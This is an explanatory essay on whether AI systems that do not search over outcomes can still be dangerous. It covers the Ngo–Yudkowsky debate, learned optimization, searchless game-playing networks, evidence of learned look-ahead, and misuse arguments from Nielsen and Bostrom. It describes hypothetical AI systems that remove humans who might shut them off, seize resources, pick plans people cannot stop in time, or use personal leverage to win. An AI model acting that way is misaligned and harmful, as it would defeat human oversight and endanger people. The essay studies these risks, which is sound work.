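# Hazards from capable AI systems that do not search over outcomes

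## What is a capable AI system that does not search over outcomes?

Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous concern systems that search over outcomes while they run. Such a system predicts where each available action would lead and picks the one whose outcome scores best. It may find actions that its designers never considered and would have forbidden. Other writers hold that capable AI is hazardous even without this search, because people can misuse it, people and institutions can do the searching themselves, and a prediction can change the event it describes. How much the two positions disagree depends on what counts as search and where it takes place. The example used throughout is a person asking an AI system for a plan to cure a disease.

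### Two ways to answer one request

A planner handles the request by drawing up candidate plans, such as a trial of an existing drug or a new gene therapy. It predicts what would happen if someone carried out each plan, scores each predicted result (perhaps by the number of patients cured), and returns the plan with the highest score(result(plan)). Generating candidates and comparing them is search, and the search is consequentialist when it compares candidates by their expected effects in the world. The word "consequentialist" does not refer to a moral theory here, as Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a chess program as a narrow case, because it chooses moves only by their expected effect on the board. People do the same thing across domains, as when someone chooses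 a chess move to win a game, so that the prize money can pay for a rental car to fetch milk. A disease planner would also have to cross domains, from chemistry to hospital budgets.

A language model can meet the same request without drawing up any alternatives. In training, its developers adjusted its numerical parameters until it gave good answers to questions of this type, and now it writes the answer it learned to write, word by word. A network like this is an amortised policy, which means it directly gives an answer that would otherwise take a search. The search happened in training, and every later use draws on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a neural network that proposes a chess move at once with a program that works through a tree of possible continuations. The paper calls what the network does "implicit planning",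 so in that sense the network still plans, though it doesn't compare alternatives when it proposes a move.

The two systems could write identical plans, so a reader could not tell from a plan which system wrote it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

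Some programs search, but not over outcomes. For example, a program might compare possible causes of the disease by how well each fits the patient records. It ranks explanations, and the ranking does not depend on what will happen once somebody reads the result. Being a language model does not rule out searching over outcomes, because a model can do this at runtime without any programmer having written a search routine. If it lists several treatments in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), estimates what each would achieve and picks the best, it has done what the planner does.

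### Oracles, predictors and agents

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The definition doesn't specify how it finds the answers. A planner that prints its best plan and stops is an oracle, and so is a language model that answers without searching over outcomes.

A predictor outputs probabilities for events and is not designed to choose its outputs for their effects. For the disease, it might give a 30 per cent chance that a given drug halves deaths within five years, and its users would then choose which drug to use. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar system called "Scientist AI", in which a world model generates theories to explain data and an inference machine answers questions with explicit uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea further and bases its case for safety partly on consequence-invariance, which means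 that the training process never rewards or selects a model for the real-world effects of its deployed outputs.

An agentic system makes plans towards objectives and acts on them over many steps. To run an experiment, it would order the reagents, hire a laboratory, read the results and revise its plan. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have almost no affordances.

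An AI system can still search over outcomes after its affordances are removed. Holden Karnofsky's distinction between "tool" AI and "agent" AI shows why. He drew it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both systems calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool explains it to a user along with the alternatives. Karnofsky's tool therefore performs the same search over outcomes as the agent, but does not execute the result.

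### Where the search can sit

Search can take place in training. A learning algorithm tries settings of a network's parameters and moves towards those that do better on a training objective. On Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this makes the algorithm an optimizer, whether or not the trained network is one. If graders scored thousands of earlier treatment plans by how patients fared, a model trained on those scores carries the results of a completed search over outcomes. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat what won last time. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection kept the spiders whose webs did. A change in the environment reveals these cases, because the behavior stays fitted to the old conditions, as human genes did after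 people invented birth control. A disease model that learned from last decade's trials would have the same weakness if the pathogen changed.

Search can also take place inside the system at runtime, as it does in the planner. Developers may build it in, or training may produce it without their intending it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a training process that searches for a network that performs well may find one that itself runs a search, with an objective the programmers never specified. They describe the conditions under which this happens as very poorly understood.

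The search can also happen in an outer loop, a process outside the model that requests many outputs, selects among them and asks again. A medical team could ask the language model for a hundred plans, have specialists estimate the results, keep the best five and request variations on those. The team and the model together search over outcomes, even though no single answer involves a comparison. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on what it returns, can replace the team. Bengio and colleagues describe how their own non-agentic system would become an agent if a user asked it what to do to achieve some goal, carried out the answer, and kept feeding back the observations that followed.

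Ruling out runtime search inside the system leaves the search in training and the outer loop untouched.

### The search argument

The best-known statement of the case against search comes from a September 2021 text conversation between Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's Futures team, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. They debated on two days in chat channels that MIRI had set up, and Nate Soares moderated. Yudkowsky opened by calling alignment extremely difficult. He asked readers not to report any of his replies as his main idea, since he was answering one particular person's doubts. He later commented that he had not talked much about consequentialism until people began to dispute it.

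1. Hard problems are search problems. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that, on his model of intelligence, solving them means finding inputs to a "result function" such that a scoring function rates the result highly. For the disease, the inputs are actions, the result function is the world's response to them, and the score counts the patients who recover.
2. A search strong enough for the hardest problems finds plans that work in a complicated and changing world. As Soares put it in his notes, a plan that reliably steers events into a narrow band has to contain ways of correcting its course when something gets in the way.
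3. Most strong plans acquire resources and remove obstacles, because these help with almost any goal. The humans who might switch the system off are among the obstacles. The dialogue mentions such "convergent instrumental strategies" without arguing for them at length. Yudkowsky's illustration was a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. That killing its programmers would produce more paperclips is a truth about the world, and the machine needs no malice for it to matter.
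4. So the danger comes with the search. In Yudkowsky's words, "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search".

The time machine has no mind and compares no plans, which shows how broadly Yudkowsky was using the word. He described a cat in a similar way. Each time the cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and those parts later respond by something like looking up a pattern. Because of that history, the responses are all directed towards catching the mouse, though it is hard to find any search in the cat at the moment it pounces. Soares concluded that a plan able to steer history is frightening whatever produced it. This broad claim applies to the language model as much as to the planner, provided the model can write plans that good. The search argument is the narrower claim that runtime consequentialist search is what makes advanced AI dangerous.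 Only this narrower claim implies that a system without such search would be safe.

Yudkowsky argued that safe and limited designs do not come by default, though he did not call them impossible. A system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills share nearly everything. He similarly expected training on sufficiently difficult intellectual work to produce machinery that could also be used to take over the world. As exceptions, he allowed that a superhuman prover of formal theorems might well not be agentic, and that a system that only analyses data it had no part in producing would lack one dangerous property of working science.

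### Ngo's hope for systems that understand much and pursue little

Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build AI far better than people at understanding the world and yet much less agentic. He attributed human ambition to our evolution in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded power, and argued that networks trained mainly to make predictions or answer questions get little practice at surviving or gaining power. He saw the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for his view, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks with very little agency. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on masses of memorised shallow patterns, and that he did not expect adding more of them to produce general intelligence.

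In a written case later that month, Ngo compared a question-answering AI to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but apply it badly to science, because it did not evolve for that purpose. An AI that had learned only to answer questions, even at human level, might have about as much trouble using its intelligence to influence the world. Beth Barnes objected in a margin comment that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more closely related than chimpanzee society and science. This seems to be the weakest part of the analogy, since a system that can predict which treatment will work must already represent what treatments do.

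Some of the disagreement had little to do with search. Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups would have AI that could become lethal if they scaled it up. He thought one of those groups would have to do something drastic in that time to stop everyone else. He saw no use for a safe but modest system in doing this, and kept asking what Ngo would do with one. Ngo said he would use it for alignment research, which he expected AI to do at a superhuman level before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept the argument about powerful plans and reject only the further claim that humanity needs them. A separate question is whether anyone would choose the modest system, since Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on generalist agents.

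### Why an oracle may fail the condition

Early in the conversation, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems was safer than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." For example, a printed treatment plan has effects as soon as a doctor reads it. Ngo later proposed a planner that works out what would succeed in a hypothetical situation and leaves others to carry it out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be noticeably less dangerous, but pointed out that anyone could give it the actual world as the hypothetical situation, and that it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from an agent.

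Raemon (2022) extends this worry in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the example, people ask an honest oracle for a plan to cure cancer. If every possible plan were ranked by how likely it is to work, Wentworth says, most of the plans near the top would acquire resources, and most of those would do so in ways hostile to human values, because human values are complicated and a search for effectiveness alone does not account for them. The problem arises even though nobody has built an agent, because a good plan has to be found among exponentially many bad ones. Having people inspect the plans helps only if they can recognise a bad one. Armstrong had noticed that tools that rank plans by results have a worse problem, which is that a plan people would abandon halfway scores badly, so the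 top plans will tend to be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Soares argued in a comment on Raemon's post that the world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, since each experiment can come out several ways and the contingencies multiply quickly. A plan of manageable length would have to include a reasoner that reads the results and decides what to do next. So an oracle's best plan for curing a disease might well be to run an agent.

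Ngo replied to Raemon that the argument reads just as well if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs beat grandmasters and do no harm. He was willing to concede the conclusion if the task was "take over the galaxy". This leaves open why curing cancer would fall on the dangerous side. Commenter Garrett Baker answered that a chess program has information only about the board, so its designers can specify the goal completely, which they cannot do for a system that has information about the wider world. His answer explains why chess is safe but not where tasks become dangerous, and a defender of the argument admitted in the same discussion that nobody knows where that threshold is.

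Raemon's oracle does not meet the condition of not searching over outcomes, however the threshold question is answered, because it searches for effective plans while it runs, even if it only prints them. The language model that writes its learned answer meets the condition, as does a predictor that arrives at its probabilities without comparing plans.

Even these can be hard to classify. Arbital observes that an AI that imitates a human planner must represent planning somewhere inside itself. Astral Codex Ten imagines a perfect text predictor that continues a story about a malevolent superintelligence so accurately that it must contain a working model of one. How capable a system without search can be depends partly on whether a network could write such things well without running the search itself. If a highly capable system exists and nothing inside it ever compares courses of action by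 their results, the search argument gives no reason to fear it. But people will still put questions to it, choose among its answers and act on them, so we still need to ask how much of the risk from advanced AI remains.

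## Can a system be highly capable without searching when it runs?

In some domains it can. Some networks play Go or chess better than nearly all people without any programmed search. They play much better when a search program is added. Some also look ahead internally, although nobody programmed them to, which makes it hard to rule out search in any capable network.

### Training a network to reproduce a search

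The clearest example of an amortised policy comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a board position, assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. Training starts from random play and repeats four steps.

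1. In each position the program runs a tree search. It follows promising moves into possible futures, has the network evaluate the positions it reaches, and returns more often to moves that turn out well. In the first training run it did this 1,600 times per move, in about 0.4 seconds.
2. The program counts how often the search visited each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, which usually favour stronger moves than the network's first guess did.
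3. After the game, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z the actual result, while p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for those from the search. The first guess moves closer to what the search found.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which therefore find better moves to copy.

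After training, AlphaGo Zero can play without search by choosing the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Silver and colleagues tested this with a version that had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means a 75 per cent chance of winning. If the scale holds for a gap this large, the odds favour the version with search by more than 100,000 to one.

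AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, scored 3,144 in the same comparison. So within about two years, a network without search had almost caught up with a searching program that could beat a professional. A company that wants the strongest player will keep the search. But the comparison with AlphaGo Fan seems more useful for judging whether a searchless system could become capable enough to be dangerous, because danger depends on what a system can do, not on whether a better one exists.

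In Go, the search used in training could try out any move, because the rules determine exactly what happens next. Most real-world problems lack this advantage. Nobody has a comparably exact simulator of patients, for example, so developers who wanted an amortised policy for curing diseases would need good answers from another source, perhaps old trial records or a slower system that reasons its way to each answer. For some skills, such as persuasion, a model may be able to learn enough from human writing.

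### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) separated the two stages completely in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate, or roughly 8,864 days of computing for all 15.3 billion. They then trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To choose a move, their program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

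The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this from memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Ruoss and colleagues are unsure why the network's two ratings differ so much. They suggest, among other explanations, that it makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do.

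They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. The table shows those results alongside the Go ratings. Go and chess ratings are on separate scales, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful.

| Program | Network alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
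| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Searchless chess has improved since then. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report from the Leela project, presents networks that beat those of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size and with less computation. One of them finds the only drawing move in a position that requires recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can never break. Engines that search are still stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with its search, though these come from a different rating list than the 2,895 figure and are not directly comparable with it.

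Ruoss and colleagues specify that their program plays without "explicit search". It still compares every legal move by its estimated chance of winning, which on a strict definition is already a search over outcomes, one move deep. Leela's policy network is a clearer example of playing without search, because it produces probabilities for all the moves in one pass. It did about as well in the tournament, with a rating of 2,292 against 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' program.

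The program of Ruoss and colleagues also had help from Stockfish, an engine that searches, in finishing some of the games that its searchless network had effectively won. In completely won positions, several moves would all score close to 100 per cent, and the network might begin one route to checkmate and then switch to another. Sometimes it failed to win at all. The researchers therefore had Stockfish pick the move whenever the best five all scored above 99 per cent.

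### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A chess network without a programmed search could be relying on a great many rules of thumb, or it could have learned to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the internals of Leela's policy network to find out which it does, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough.

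Their main technique, activation patching, replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from a slightly altered board and measures how the output changes. The network stores information square by square. When the researchers replaced the information for the square where the player's following move would land, two turns ahead, the probability of the correct first move typically fell from about 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing the information for most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also disabled a single connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, between the later move's square and the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, to predict where the later move would land. It was 92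 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues studied look-ahead along a single line of play. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is "what one might call *search*". Later work comes closer to testing this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the last were faint. In positions with two good continuations, damaging the information about one often led the network to choose the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Leela network and found that the two moves it rated highest depended on largely separate internal features, with an average overlap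 of about 7 per cent. The network therefore seems to process rival moves in parallel. Nobody has shown that it generates lines of play and scores them one after another, as a programmed search does, but it may no longer be accurate to say that it does not search.

Language models do something similar with words. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the second line began, though they had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

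Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested the same idea with a simpler method on 23 open models. They changed a model's internal state at the end of the first line and observed the effect on the second. In one case, a second line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They found such planning even in models with one billion parameters and call it a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), however, found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that planning grows with model size in the Qwen-3 family (a model planning to write "accountant" will write "an" before it), but that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead when they complete couplets.

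The model prepares for a word that it will write, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it considers what a reader will do afterwards, so this is not the kind of consequentialist search that worries people. The results do show that training can produce planning that nobody asked for, within a single forward pass, where no one reading the output would notice it.

### How could anyone show that search is absent?

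Observing a network's behaviour is not enough to determine whether it searches when it runs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines chess puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong. In thousands of them, the network's middle layers had reached the right move before later layers replaced it with a safer one. The look-ahead was working normally, and weakening the network's preference for safe play let it solve 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. A tester who saw only the moves would have concluded that the network could not find the winning line.

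Reading the internal state is better, but probe results can also mislead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a future output that a probe can detect from information that causes the output. Only an intervention such as patching can establish causation. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), a signal of paths not taken might mean that the network computed their consequences, that it merely stores facts about how situations are related, or that the probe itself learned to reconstruct the answer.

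A negative result is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had improvised the rest or their tools had missed the plan. A convincing test for the absence of lookahead would therefore have to start by showing that the method detects it in a network known to look ahead, such as Leela's. The testers would then apply the same interventions to the new system on tasks where looking ahead would help, and a negative result would apply only to those tasks.

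Developers have more control over search outside a single forward pass than within one. They can withhold tools, stop the model from writing out its reasoning, and prevent programs from calling it in a loop. They can also limit the number of layers in the network, which caps the number of steps any internal search could take. Developers can therefore realistically aim to rule out long, open-ended search, but no current method can guarantee that nothing inside the network ever compares two options.

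### A plan with a trillion branches

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Soares objects that nobody can write out a full plan in advance. This suggests that some tasks need reasoning at runtime, however well the network has learned. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that finding a cure takes twelve experiments in a row and that each can come out in ten ways. A complete plan needs ten branches after the first experiment, a hundred after the second, and a trillion after the twelfth. A computer that wrote a thousand branches per second would take about 32 years to finish, and nearly all of those branches would cover situations that never arise.

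The medical team doesn't need the whole tree, though. It can run the first experiment, give the model the result and ask what to do next, which takes twelve questions instead of a trillion branches. The commenter nostalgebraist made a similar point under the post, that a plan is far easier to specify if it can include an instruction to observe something and then compute the next step from it. A chess network plays this way, responding well to each position without having a plan for the whole game.

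For this reply to hold, the model must have learned a sensible answer for any situation that might come up, including ones its training never covered, and each answer must take account of experiments that are still several steps away. Chess networks manage this in chess, but the program that drifted between two routes to checkmate did so because it kept no record of which one it had been following. A medical model that is asked afresh each time could abandon a promising line of research in the same way, unless somebody keeps notes and includes them in the question.

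Asking again doesn't make every oracle safe either. Another commenter, Martin Randall, imagined an oracle that searches for whatever is most likely to win a chess game. It advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for another plan. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose. This oracle searches over outcomes in the whole world. A network that has learned only to reproduce good chess moves could not give that answer because it can output only chess moves.

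Soares later agreed that it may be possible to compress plans for chess without including a full reasoner, but wrote that it matters how the plan was compressed and what sort of cognition was involved. That seems right, and it narrows his original objection. The objection still rules out a single written plan that a team could inspect from beginning to end before starting, but it does not show that the system answering each of the twelve questions has to search. Whatever happens inside the model, the team and the model together will still adapt to events much as an agent would.

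### What reasoning models and agents have changed

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 could not be run at a greater search depth, whereas MuZero could. Operators of MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs, can let it look at more possible futures before it moves. Yudkowsky expected the system that kills us to have a similar setting that makes it more dangerous when somebody turns it up. This was partly why he doubted that artificial general intelligence would look exactly like GPT-3.

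Developers have since gained several ways to make a language model do more computation when it runs. They can let a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought before it answers, in which it may try an approach, notice a flaw, and try another. They can let an agent run code or look things up, and revise its plan if the results are poor. They can also start many copies on the same problem and keep the best result. The leading systems of late 2026 do all of these things. They generate and compare candidates while they run, and when the candidates are actions compared by their expected outcomes, this is consequentialist search. Developments have supported Yudkowsky's view on this point, although the network that produces each step is still recognisably a descendant of GPT-3.

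A searchless system is now a design choice, and it goes against the direction in which the leading developers are moving. A developer could take an existing network and prevent it from writing out its working, retrying or using tools. A developer could also train a network to give a reasoning model's final answers directly, without the working, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its own searches. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is a similar but more ambitious choice, since it would give up goal-directed planning from the start.

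If board games are a guide, the resulting network would be clearly weaker than the searching system it learned from but might still match searching systems a few years older. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained to copy an expert system is unlikely to do much better than that expert. It is much less certain whether the pattern holds for medicine or engineering, where nobody can generate 15 billion reliable training examples by running an engine.

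### Ngo's list and the Riemann hypothesis

Ngo had asked where the danger was supposed to begin. His reply to Raemon, part of which concerned chess, contained a list of nine tasks, and he invited readers to put each of them in place of curing cancer and see whether the argument still worked:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
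- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

He thought that the argument clearly failed for task A and very probably failed for B, and he guessed that it also failed for C. He was prepared to concede that it held for task I. That left tasks D through H, to which the argument applies in exactly the same form. When other commenters pressed him, he explained that he wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. A very powerful agent might do something terrible when asked to play chess, but we could infer little from that about whether chess requires such an agent.

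A commenter called DaemonicSigil answered that most programs anyone could imagine for these tasks would search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as chess programs do. In this view, a task is safe to hand over if it is easy or well isolated from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be hard but isolated, while founding a company would be hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil could only offer an example that should be well above the line, a company that has to make money from a real product in a competitive industry.

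Two tasks on Ngo's list have changed status since he wrote it. Task A no longer needs a programmed search, at least in fast games, because Ruoss and colleagues' network plays blitz at grandmaster level without looking more than one move deep. Task C has now been done. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open when Ngo wrote his list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

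The proof is substantial evidence about capability in an isolated domain, because an AI system helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics without needing any influence over the outside world. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on what anybody does after reading it, and a checker can verify it without trusting the system that wrote it. This fits both Ngo's and DaemonicSigil's guesses about C. A cure for cancer has no such checker, so somebody has to give it to patients and wait to see whether it works.

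The result is no evidence about what a searchless system can do. Claude is a general-purpose model that reasons at length and can work as an agent, and it almost certainly found a proof of this size by trying approaches and discarding many of them. That is runtime search, even though it ranks candidates by whether they prove the theorem rather than by their effects on the world. The result also doesn't quite support Ngo's hope that the first AI to manage such a task would be hardly agentic at all. To test a searchless system on task C, a network that had never seen the proof would have to write it without drafts, retries or feedback from the checker.

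## Why might capability be dangerous when no AI is planning anything?

An AI system that has no goals and never looks ahead or compares plans may still provide information that helps people carry out their own plans, including harmful ones. For example, researchers who design gene therapies need viruses that enter human cells without alerting the immune system. A network that had learned to predict how such viruses behave could help them cure inherited diseases, but the same predictions could help somebody who wanted to start a pandemic.

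### Nielsen's argument

Michael Nielsen (2025) builds a general argument on cases like this in *ASI existential risk*. He defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

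He then asks whether nature contains a "recipe for ruin", a technology so cheap and easy to make that a few people could use it to end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of one. If such recipes exist, systems that speed up science might soon find some that would otherwise take centuries to discover, and would reduce the expertise needed to use them.

A few people would probably try to use capable AI to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

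AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects other developers, such as militaries and open-source groups, to set different limits or none. He also thinks unguarded systems are easier to build, because understanding reality is a fixed goal, while the rules about what a model may reveal depend on changing social agreement. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. This shows how weak safeguards are once anyone can download a model's parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can keep enforcing its safeguards, but this protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable model.

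Nielsen doesn't apply this reasoning to runtime search, but it applies there too. A developer who leaves search out of a system safeguards only that system. Other developers can still build systems that search, and anyone who obtains the model can add search with a scaffold.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's recipe for ruin is an extreme version of an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

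As an example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 that a nuclear bomb could be made with just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this to luck.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

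- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity would survive every "black ball", his term for a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it.

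The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He also describes black balls that involve no malicious individuals, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first.

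Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random. He argues that engineers develop technologies in traceable steps, so researchers could map the possibilities and find the black balls in advance. This seems sensible for deciding what to fund, but a good map would also show an attacker where to look. Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, since experiences such as life under totalitarian rule help create it. But Bostrom estimates that halving its size might cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one willing person is enough for some weapons.

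### What Nielsen changed in 2026

In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. This new question makes his argument easier to defend, because AI could make the world more vulnerable even if nobody finds a recipe for ruin.

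The essay also gives the example of Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that learned from the genetic sequences of roughly 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the model does very badly when asked for a virus that infects humans. But they warn that further training might undo this protection, and gene-therapy researchers have good reasons to do that training. Evo 2 models biological sequences and does not plan, so building AI without search would not remove this danger.

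Nielsen concludes that safety has to come mostly from outside the AI system. Societies controlled fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, rather than by making safe matches. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and expects companies to do too little of it because its benefits go to everyone.

He finds it plausible that AI could escape human control, and he rejects the reading that he is worried only about misuse. He treats loss of control as a special case of too much destructive power in one place. So his essays support the view that capability is dangerous no matter who has it, but they don't show that searching over outcomes adds little to the danger.

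### When a person supplies the planning

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips realises that people are made of useful material, works out how to overpower them, and turns them into paperclips. To do this, it needs three properties that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards as dangerous in combination: advanced capability, planning towards objectives, and strategic awareness, meaning an accurate picture of what power over people would make possible.

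In a modified version of the story, only the capability belongs to the machine.

1. A company builds a system that is superb at the technical work of paperclip production but has no strategic awareness and cannot make long-term plans.
2. A person who wants power takes charge of it. He breaks his plan into steps that the system can carry out, decides when to act and when to wait, hides the operation, and runs more copies as it succeeds.
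3. Everybody else dies or permanently loses any say over the future.

The machine never has to discover that power is useful, because its owner already knows.

The example does not fully exclude search, since a system that optimises factories may well do so by comparing possible designs. But the outcome would be the same if the owner instead used an amortised policy, which produces a design without comparing alternatives.

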